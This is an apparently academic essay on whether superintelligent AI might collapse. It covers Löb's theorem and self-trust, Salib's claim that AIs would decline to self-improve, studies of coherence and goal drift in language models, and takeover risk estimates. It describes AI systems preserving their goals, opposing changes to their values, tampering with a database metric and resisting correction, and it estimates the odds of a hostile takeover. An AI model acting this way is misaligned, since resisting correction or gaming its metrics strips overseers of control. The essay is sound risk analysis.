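The agent could use a stronger system. Call the original system T0, and let T1 be T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves P, then P" for every statement P. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T0, but not one that uses T1, because by Löb's theorem T1, like T0, can't prove that everything it proves is true. Extending T1 in the same way gives T2, which lets an agent approve a successor that uses T1. T3 does the same for T2, and so on.

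If the seed system starts with T50, its first successor must use T49 and its second T48. The fiftieth uses T0 and can't approve another of its own kind. Each successor may be faster and know more about seeds than its predecessor, but its proof system is weaker. Starting with a higher system allows more successors, but the sequence still ends. Mathematicians can extend the list beyond every finite level, but any descent from there still reaches T0 in a finite number of steps.

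An agent that acts only on proof has the same trouble trusting its later self as it has trusting a successor. Its plans often rely on decisions that it will make later, when it has more information. It could still carry out any plan that it had proved correct from beginning to end, but it couldn't leave anything to its later judgement. This would cripple the seed system, because it can't know in advance which vault will have the next fungus.

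### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a technical way round the problem. They wrote an unspecified number, κ, into the axioms in place of a fixed level such as 50 or 49. The agent trusts a proof about κ only after replacing κ with κ − 1. Each agent in the chain can then use the same axioms as its maker, even though trust still passes from a higher level to a lower one. They thought this only partly solved the underlying puzzle, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide.

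Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied systems that assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. They proved that such a system can be right about its own probabilities to any precision short of exact.

A self-referring sentence shows how this works. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 1". If the system gave G a probability of 0.9, it would be certain that G was true, and so would have to give it a probability of 1. The same contradiction follows from any other probability below 1, so the system must give G a probability of exactly 1. G is then false, yet the system is certain of it. But the system is also certain that G's probability is above every number less than 1. A sentence like this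 produces a contradiction in a logic that allows only true and false, but here it produces only an error smaller than any positive number.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves the longer it runs. The method has a form of self-trust. On the assumption that a later version of itself will give a statement a probability above 0.9, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 0.9 or more. The seed system could use something similar to defer to a successor that had thought for longer. The guarantee is only approximate and holds only in the long run, so it might fail for any particular decision. It also covers only the successor's beliefs, so it doesn't show that the successor has the right goal.

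Most systems don't need these methods, because they don't act only on proof. The gardens appoint a new director after checking references and holding an interview, without proving that the director will look after the seeds. A trained neural network also produces its outputs without proving that they serve a goal. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about itself, not how confident an agent may become from evidence.

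The seed system could, for example, test its proposed successor on 10,000 past decisions about vaults. If the successor made no bad choices, the system could be 95 per cent confident that the successor's error rate was below about 3 in 10,000, as long as future decisions resembled the past ones. But the successor may face new diseases, or may behave well only because it recognises the test. Relying on evidence lets the system avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but leaves it with some doubt about what its successor will want.

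### Whether an AI would decline to build a successor

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks this doubt would stop many AI systems from improving themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he starts from the usual reason for fearing superintelligence, that a system much more capable than its makers might have different goals and they might be unable to control it. An AI considering whether to build something more capable than itself would face the same risk. Salib concludes that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Chalmers had already mentioned this possibility as one of his motivational defeaters.

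Salib emphasises the threat that an improved AI would pose to the original, but an AI with an impersonal goal would have a similar reason for caution. Suppose, as before, that the present seed system expects to save 90 per cent of the collection and that its fiftieth successor would save 97 per cent if it still had the same goal. If the goal changed anywhere along the way, no seeds would survive. The fifty rewrites are worth making only if the total risk of losing the goal is below about 7 per cent, which means a risk below about 0.15 per cent at each rewrite. If the risk were 1 per cent at each rewrite, the goal would have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving and the system could expect to save about 59 per cent of the seeds, so it should stay as it is.

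Another of Gallow's results gives this a little support. He found that randomly chosen desires slightly favour acts that leave less to chance, at least if the desires are normally distributed. He added that enhancing one's own mind seems, if anything, to leave more to chance, because Sia wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards.

An AI might find it easier to pass on its goal than its human makers did. If the goal is an explicit line in its program, it can copy that line into its successor, though it must still make sure the successor interprets the words the same way. Copying would be much harder if the goal was spread over billions of weights that nobody could read. A superintelligence might learn to read them, and would then lose this reason to hold back from building a successor. Salib's argument would then predict a delay, and its length would depend on how hard it is to pass on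 a goal reliably.

The system also has to recognise the danger before it acts. A program might become good enough at programming to improve itself before it understood that the result could have different goals. Humans understand the danger and build more capable AI anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to do so. An AI could reason the same way. If the seed system expects a competitor to take over its vaults and save only half of the seeds, staying as it is will yield 50 per cent. Going ahead at a risk of 1 per cent per rewrite will yield 59 per cent, so it should now take the risk.

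Salib's argument also works only if the AI cares whether its present goals survive. A hedonistic agent would judge a successor by the successor's own goals, so it would see a successor with easily achieved goals as an improvement. If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent could let its goal lapse without violating means-rationality. Someone who expects a superintelligence to protect its goals strongly therefore has more reason than these critics do to expect it to hesitate before an intelligence explosion.

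Such hesitation might not stop the seed system from becoming more capable. It could rent more computers, or make its code run faster without changing any of its decisions, and neither step would require it to trust a mind whose goals it couldn't check.

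## What current AI systems show about coherence as capability grows

Researchers have begun to measure whether more capable AI systems are more coherent, and the results vary with the kind of coherence. More capable language models tend to have more consistent preferences and can finish longer tasks, but their mistakes on hard problems are not reliably more consistent.

### The "hot mess" conjecture

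Many warnings about superintelligence assume that it would pursue some goal single-mindedly. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this and conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans, for example, seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they have inconsistent goals and often sabotage themselves.

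He tested the idea by asking 14 scientists he knew for their judgements. All had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them drew up a list of 60 entities, which included machine learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals could explain what each entity did. Nobody ranked the list by both, and he didn't tell them his conjecture. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

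Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. He also pointed out that people may fail to see the purpose behind a more intelligent creature's actions. A crow could be just as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand less of what it does.

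### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a group that replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next. Variance is the part that changes. With squared errors, the two add up exactly:

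average error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct temperature for a vault is −18 °C, and four imaginary systems each set it four times.

| System | Settings (°C) | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | −14, −14, −14, −14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| X | −14, −22, −14, −22 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Y | −13, −19, −13, −19 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69% |
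| Z | −16.5, −18.5, −16.5, −18.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 80% |

System Y's average setting is −16, which is 2 degrees too warm, so its squared bias is 4. Each of its settings is 3 degrees from that average, so its variance is 9. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

W and X are equally inaccurate, but W always makes the same mistake. W might have the wrong goal, such as saving electricity, or the right goal and a faulty thermometer, so a consistent error doesn't prove a consistent purpose. Z is about ten times as accurate as Y, yet its error-incoherence is higher. A system can therefore become much more reliable while its remaining mistakes become more random.

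Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and software repairs that had to pass automatic tests. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

For every task and model, error-incoherence was higher when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were more random. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

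The results for model size were less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, more random, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance). The larger models moved towards the right point but still couldn't follow a steady path to it.

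*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The critique adds that the small models in the imitation experiment missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, and that their bias therefore doesn't show how a system with a wrong goal would behave. It also objects to the measure itself, under which a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time.

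An unsigned reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of this. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of their writing overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and say their most robust finding is the effect of longer reasoning and action.

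They also have a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves from one internal state to the next as it produces text, and hardly any of the possible systems that do this pursue a fixed objective. The critique quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that hardly any of them write grammatical English either. Yet training reliably produces models that write well, because it doesn't pick a system at random. The rarity of a property among possible systems is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to train.

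Averaging can also reduce random errors, but not consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If system Y averaged nine independent settings, its variance would drop from 9 to 1 and its total error from 13 to 5, with variance making up only a fifth of the remaining error. But averaging requires repeated attempts, which the seed system could make when calculating a temperature but not when sowing the last barley seed.

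### Preferences in larger models

An agent whose answers vary may still have stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They showed each model pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told it to choose the event it preferred. They then looked for cycles in its preferences, like the one that keeps Omohundro's traveller moving between three cities.

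If a model chose between each pair of options at random, a quarter of all trios of options would form a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The share of cycles fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1 per cent in the largest models. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and their valuations of gambles were closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

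Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about imaginary futures in which the models' preference between two events had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. This fits the theory that agents act to preserve their goals, but the models only answered questions. Mazeika and colleagues note that the result doesn't show current models resisting changes to their values.

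The main dispute about the method in *Utility Engineering* concerns its forced choice between two options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the earlier paper's high-level findings don't replicate when a model may say it is indifferent. They also put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

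Mazeika and colleagues tried to remove such effects by asking every question in both orders and combining the results. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it picks each event half the time, and the method treats it as indifferent between them. That may be right, since a person who doesn't care which of two cups of tea they get might always take the one on the left. But the habit could also hide a real inconsistency.

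*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices more realistic by having 20 models choose between two questions, or between two pieces of professional work, and then start on the one they had chosen. More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect downward trend and 0 no trend).

Six of the 20 models strongly favoured an option because of its position. Without them, the correlation for the questions was −0.60, and a version based only on the models' rank order was −0.43, which is weak enough to be due to chance. For the professional work, a similar exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because they consider cycles incoherent whether the cause is a habit of favouring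 a position or conflicting preferences.

A small fee could help decide between these interpretations. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options, and the experimenter starts charging a fee for whichever comes first. If the model is indifferent between the options, it should switch to the second. If it keeps picking the first, anyone who controls the order can charge it repeatedly, as a ticket seller could with Omohundro's traveller.

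### Consistent rankings that don't guide action

A model might rank events consistently without caring which of them happens. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. Each model's rankings were consistent enough that a utility function fitted to some of its choices predicted about 94 per cent of the rest.

Zhou and Ackerman then entered the models in imaginary writing competitions. They promised each model that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if its essay, grant proposal, accident report or translation won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other AI models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promises.

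Work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort beat work done without one about 77 per cent of the time. They may not have believed the promise, although they did respond to some promises. When a win would fund something harmful, their work beat neutral work only about 40 per cent of the time, possibly because their training had discouraged them from helping such causes.

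Even a ranking with few cycles is weak evidence of a goal if it has no effect on effort. The choices in Wang and colleagues' study are better evidence because they determined what the models did next. More capable models were more inclined to avoid long, tedious jobs, such as alphabetizing words, compared with creative jobs of the same length. But an aversion to tedious work is still far from a final goal that a system would pursue for a hundred years.

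Consistency is also harder to achieve when an agent has to weigh amounts and probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 20 per cent. If the doctor diagnoses one patient at 30 per cent but declares another healthy at 50 per cent, no single weighting of the two errors explains both decisions.

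Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked for this kind of consistency in medical decisions. They asked models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used both sets of answers to infer how heavily each model seemed to weigh the possible mistakes. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent. All of them struggled to describe the weights that their own decisions implied, or to adopt different weights when told to.

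*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result. None of the six models tested gave numerical answers to different types of question that could all come from a single set of dollar values. The disagreements were sometimes large enough to reverse which of two offers a model preferred. This is compatible with a low rate of cycles. A model could always rank orchids above barley and barley above wheat, yet give very different estimates of how much more the orchids are worth. The seed system would need those amounts to decide whether a risky rescue of the orchids was worth a guaranteed loss of barley.

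### Keeping to a task over time

The preference tests use short questions, whereas the seed system has to keep working for a century. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson tested whether language models can work coherently for a long time by having them run a simulated vending machine business. They isolated this ability by keeping every sub-task very simple, yet the models' performance often got worse over a long run. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites this as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

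Developers have since made the test harder. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a similar test, reports that Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and that a version called Arena has several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* also warns that a final result alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent may lose money because it forgot an order, which is a failure of coherence, or because it set a bad price, which isn't necessarily one.

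METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

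A simplified calculation shows how this bears on coherence. Suppose a task consists of one-minute steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. A system that finishes 3.5-minute tasks half the time can fail at about 18 per cent of steps, while one that finishes 16-hour tasks half the time can fail at only about 0.07 per cent. Real tasks often allow corrections, so a system can also succeed by noticing and repairing its mistakes. Either way, to finish a long task, the system has to keep many actions directed at one result.

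The evidence is still indirect. A model may need far less time than a human, so finishing a task that takes a human 16 hours doesn't show that it can sustain work for 16 hours. A model that knew more about programming could also finish longer tasks without being any better at keeping track of them. METR's figures are compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can fail less often at long tasks while the failures that remain are more random, as with system Z and the vault.

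### Drifting from a goal or a character

A system can also work steadily toward the wrong goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested whether AI agents would drift from a goal given in their instructions. They exposed some agents to competing goals and had others first pursue a different goal as a means to the main one. The runs could exceed 100,000 tokens.

All the agents drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and when something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. Imitation seems to be part of the explanation, because the agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern the record of a run contained as that record grew. Suppose the gardens tell the seed system to cut its electricity use for six months to pay for new freezers. With six months of records about saving electricity, it might go on doing so when it should be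 buying the freezers.

Researchers have also studied drift in the character a model presents, which is usually a helpful assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. In another, instructions that encouraged a group of models to debate made their characters less stable.

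*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, tracked how far the internal activity of three models moved from the pattern typical of the assistant in conversations where other AI models played the user. All three drifted in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Gemma 2 also drifted in some writing tasks, but probably because it was doing what the users wanted by adopting a particular creative voice.

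These studies don't show whether drift falls as capability rises. The three models in *The Assistant Axis* come from different companies and differ in more than capability. It is also unclear how fully the assistant's character was defined in the first place. *Attractor States* reports the view that training never fully specified the assistant, so models fill in the gaps with patterns from their training text. A change of manner late in a conversation might then reflect one of these gaps rather than a departure from an established character.

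There is less evidence about groups of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined one attack. They might have shared a plan, or they might have been similar programs reacting to the same messages in similar ways. The number alone isn't enough to tell whether they formed a group agent or how long they could have kept acting together.

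### Answers, goals and identity

A model that gives different answers to the same question may still have the same goal. If a faulty sensor leads the seed system to set a vault to −13 °C one day and −19 °C the next, saving the seeds may still be its goal on both days.

Goal drift looks closer to the loss of a goal, but researchers measure it through behaviour. One test would be to remind a drifting agent of its instructions. If it returned to its original work, it had probably lost track of the goal. If it understood the reminder and still pursued something else, its goal might have changed. The result would be hard to interpret for a language model, because its goal may come only from its instructions. The reminder might then give the model its goal again rather than revive one it still had.

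The studies provide even less evidence about identity. A large enough drift in character might end the agent if the agent is the character, but not if it is the model's weights. But the distance in *The Assistant Axis* measures only how far a model's activity has moved from the assistant's. None of the studies counts the psychological connections that matter on Parfit's account.

### From current models to a superintelligence

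All these trends come from systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and some cover a narrow range. Hägele and colleagues tested leading models from the summer of 2025, and the largest of their Qwen3 models had 32 billion weights. Developers have released much stronger models since. The rate of preference cycles is already below 1 per cent in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, so we could learn little from further declines. A superintelligence with no cycles at all could still differ greatly from today's models in what it pursued and how persistently.

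Commercial pressure is a reason to expect AI systems to become more coherent in some ways. An agent that loses track of its instructions halfway through a job is worth less to its owner, so developers have an incentive to fix that problem. They have less incentive to fix a tendency to choose whichever of two equally good essays is shown first. Incoherence that rarely spoils a task could therefore persist in very capable systems, and might cause trouble only in situations that developers hadn't tested.

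Sohl-Dickstein noted that the trend he found might reverse, because sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as Omohundro predicted. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that researchers should take it as a warning sign if they ever saw intelligence and coherence rise together. The two already rise together on the preference tests, but those tests measure something much narrower than the overall consistency of purpose that his raters had in mind.

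Even if his conjecture were true, a superintelligence could still be effective. He proposed that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. Suppose one system has a capability of 100 and uses 60 per cent of it coherently, while another has 1,000 and uses 30 per cent. Their effective capabilities are 60 and 300, so the less coherent system is five times as effective.

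A commenter on the critique of *The Hot Mess of AI* similarly argues that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. The commenter distinguishes relative coherence, or how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, from absolute coherence, the ability to put many things together. A superintelligence could waste many opportunities and still coordinate more than any human organisation.

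More coherence would not make a system safe to rely on either. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two kinds, one caused by failure to learn the training objective and the other by a flaw in the objective. They expect the first kind, along with random error, to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, and they worry that flawed objectives would then cause most of the remaining error. For example, a seed system trained to raise the number in the inventory database might then edit the entry every time.

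## What a collapse would change in predictions about superintelligence

Corabi wrote about paralysis partly to ask whether superintelligence deserves the alarm it causes, and he saw the possibility as grounds for optimism. How much comfort it offers depends on which step in the case for danger a collapse would block. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce that case to two premises:

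1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" here means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. Destruction includes near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. The period considered is a few thousand years.

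The argument that AI will destroy humanity assumes that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy us. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and Cappelen and colleagues discuss four main ways this could happen. Scientific obstacles or a worldwide ban could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. If it did become powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Collapse could also make either premise false, though it is not one of the four.

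### Which premise each collapse would affect

| Collapse | Premise it could make false | Why danger might remain |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot act | The first if it comes early, the second if it comes late | The system may already have done the harm |
| It loses its goals | The second | Its new goals may be as dangerous as the old ones |
| It is no longer the same agent | Neither, in most cases | A different agent has the same abilities |
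| It is no longer one agent | The second | The parts may be dangerous separately |

A superintelligence that loses its original goal could still be dangerous. If the seed system comes to care only about a high number in the inventory database, it still needs electricity and has a reason to stop anyone from correcting the entry. It would become harmless only if its new goal gave it no reason to compete with people for resources or control.

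A loss of identity usually doesn't affect either premise. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument for catastrophe assumes only that AI systems will be very good at tasks that help them gain power, such as making money or developing weapons. It doesn't assume that they will be conscious, become persons or have humanlike beliefs and desires. If fifty rewrites turn one agent into another that is just as good at these tasks, people are in the same danger as before.

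Worries about identity could still affect the first premise indirectly. A system that expected a rewrite to end its existence might refuse it and stay less capable. Shanahan's post-reflective AI would stop at the same point, but because it has no wish for a successor.

### When a collapse would make people safer

A collapse would greatly reduce the risk if it met four conditions:

- It happens before the system does serious harm.
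- It removes the system's ability to act, and not only its identity or its idea of itself.
- It happens to nearly every powerful system.
- Developers cannot repair it.

An eventual collapse may come too late to prevent serious harm. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year. It will almost certainly collapse within a century, but it has a 77 per cent chance of still running after five years. If it can seize the world's power stations in that time, its later collapse will help very little. Some harms, such as the spread of an engineered virus, would also continue after the system collapsed.

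A collapse that happened only to superintelligent systems would leave the dangers from less capable AI in place. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different types of catastrophe dominate at different stages of AI development. Sauchelli notes that an AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human intelligence running much of the economy and many weapons. These systems would keep working if the collapse affected only far more intelligent ones.

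### Twenty systems

Suppose that developers build 20 powerful systems separately, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of collapsing before it can do serious harm. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 collapse in time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so at least one would probably keep working. For a 95 per cent chance that all 20 collapse in time, each would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of doing so.

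A shared cause of collapse would change the result. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that some flaw affects every highly intelligent system and makes all 20 collapse. If there is no such flaw, each system independently has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. Each system's overall chance of collapse is still 95 per cent, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the chance that all 20 collapse is now about 90 per cent, almost all of it from the shared flaw.

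Some arguments for collapse make it more plausible than others that the same cause would affect many systems. An unanswerable sceptical argument could affect any system intelligent enough to follow it, regardless of who built the system. A conflict between two goals would affect only systems with those goals, although companies that trained their systems in similar ways might give them the same conflicting goals. A faulty self-modification would probably affect only one system.

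The calculation overstates the danger if a system that keeps working isn't certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each working system has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, independently of the others. If none of the 20 systems ever collapsed, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 88 per cent. If each had a 95 per cent chance of collapsing in time, it would be about 10 per cent. Collapse could therefore prevent most of the danger even though at least one system would probably keep working. It would need to affect nearly every system only if a single working system would probably cause a catastrophe.

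### Developers who try again

The number of systems may also keep growing. Cappelen and colleagues imagine highly intelligent AIs that leave Earth without harming anyone. The companies that built them would have nothing to sell, so they would go back to building systems they could use. A paralysed superintelligence would disappoint its owners just as much, and they would change the design and try again.

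If each new design has an independent 10 per cent chance of avoiding the collapse, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten will avoid it. Developers would keep that design and copy it. A shared cause would make the collapse easier to overcome in one respect, because a repair that worked on one system would probably work on all of them.

Paralysis from doubt looks especially easy to repair this way, since developers would only need a design that kept acting without answering sceptical arguments. A collapse would be hard to repair if its cause were inseparable from high intelligence, so that every change that kept the system working also made it much less capable. None of the arguments for collapse has established this.

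A repairable collapse could still give people time to get better at detecting dangerous systems, or to agree on a ban. The length of the delay would depend on whether developers understood the failure. A system that visibly stopped would be easier to diagnose than one whose goals had changed unnoticed.

### Accidents and loose parts

A system that is losing its coherence may still control machinery. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Errors tend to build up over successive actions unless something corrects them, and many real actions, such as opening a dam, can't be undone.

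An accident of this kind would probably do less damage than a deliberate attack by an equally capable system, because random mistakes rarely work together the way the steps of a plan do. The damage also depends on what the system controls. A malfunctioning program that runs a chemical plant could kill thousands of people, while one that sorts photographs can do little harm.

A divided superintelligence could also be dangerous. Bales and colleagues mention that armed forces might hand control of drones to AI. If a large system broke up, the part controlling the drones could keep fighting after the part meant to restrain it had stopped giving orders. Several hostile parts might also hold one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which a stable conflict between misaligned AIs (systems whose goals conflict with human ones) prevents them from destroying humanity.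 They doubt that such a balance would survive every shift in power over thousands of years, and people could suffer badly in the meantime.

Incoherence could also make a hostile system fail. Suppose a plan to destroy humanity has 30 steps, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. The plan has about a 4 per cent chance of success. But if the system could make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 89 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues call humanity's survival of repeated attempts "incredible good luck", and expect such luck to run out eventually.

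People would probably not tolerate 50 attempts, though. Governments might ban further development after one failed attack, much as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and if nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. An accident caused by incoherence might not meet the second condition, because developers could present it as a fault that they had since fixed. Driving is also still legal even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so a heavy death toll doesn't guarantee a ban.

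### Slow growth without collapse

The first premise might also fail because progress slows, even if every system keeps working perfectly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than humans. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

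Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Each billion dollars of drug research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but can't speed up the rest, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. Physical limits are also close in some areas, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

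Thorstad adds that more computing power doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's measurements are now a candidate, because the length of tasks that models can complete half the time rose more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Thorstad could reply that task length isn't the same as intelligence, and that developers achieved this growth by spending far more on research and computing. He could also point out that rapid growth often levels off. For example,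 a well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has slowed since then.

Slow growth is more reassuring than collapse in two ways. Thorstad's obstacles come mainly from the problem of improving AI, not from the psychology of any particular system, so they would affect every project and be harder to remove by redesigning a single system. But they would leave working systems in place. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, and a system that improved slowly could still become dangerous eventually. He argues that a slower rise would give people time to react and rivals time to compete, which would make it harder for any one system to dominate the world.

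The two could also combine. The system with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If it needs fifty years to become dangerous, it will probably collapse first. But developers would have those fifty years to find out why such systems collapse and to prevent it.

### The benefits that would disappear

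A system that can't act also can't cure diseases. Thorstad quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected rapid AI progress to end hunger and poverty and reverse ageing. If every superintelligence became paralysed, people would have to pursue these goals with weaker tools. Slow growth would delay the benefits, but a permanent collapse might rule some of them out.

Plans that depend on those benefits would also change. Some people pay to have their bodies frozen in the hope that future technology will revive them, and a long delay makes this less worthwhile. Some policy researchers want AI companies to promise in advance to share any enormous profits. Thorstad thinks such promises would be less urgent if growth were slower, but would still matter.

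Sudden paralysis could also do direct harm. Cappelen and colleagues expect societies to build AI so deeply into their economies that it becomes hard to give up. If a paralysed system had been running hospitals and power grids, people could die. The botanic gardens would face a smaller version of this problem. Staff who still knew how to run the vaults could take over when the seed system stopped, but if the gardens had dismissed their staff twenty years earlier, most of the collection might be lost.

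The best outcome would be a paralysis that stopped only drastic actions, which might happen if a superintelligence suspected it was in a simulation. But this would be closer to caution than to collapse, and developers could try to build in such caution.

### Adding collapse to an estimate of the risk

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of their four safeguards fails, given that the ones before it have failed. The result is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴) if each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of working, and about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if each has a 10 per cent chance. They allow other survival stories to be added to the calculation, so one can treat collapse as a fifth safeguard.

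| Chance that collapse saves humanity if the other four safeguards fail | Moderate estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% | 66% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 59% |
| 36% | 4.0% | 42% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 6.6% |

A sceptic would choose a figure near the top of the table. If the other four safeguards have failed, extremely powerful systems already exist, their goals conflict with human ones, and nobody can reliably stop them. Testing would have removed many of the systems prone to paralysis, so the survivors should be less likely to collapse than a superintelligence chosen at random. The sceptic could add that a collapse that stops systems from becoming powerful belongs under the first safeguard, scientific obstacles, so counting it again would overstate people's safety.

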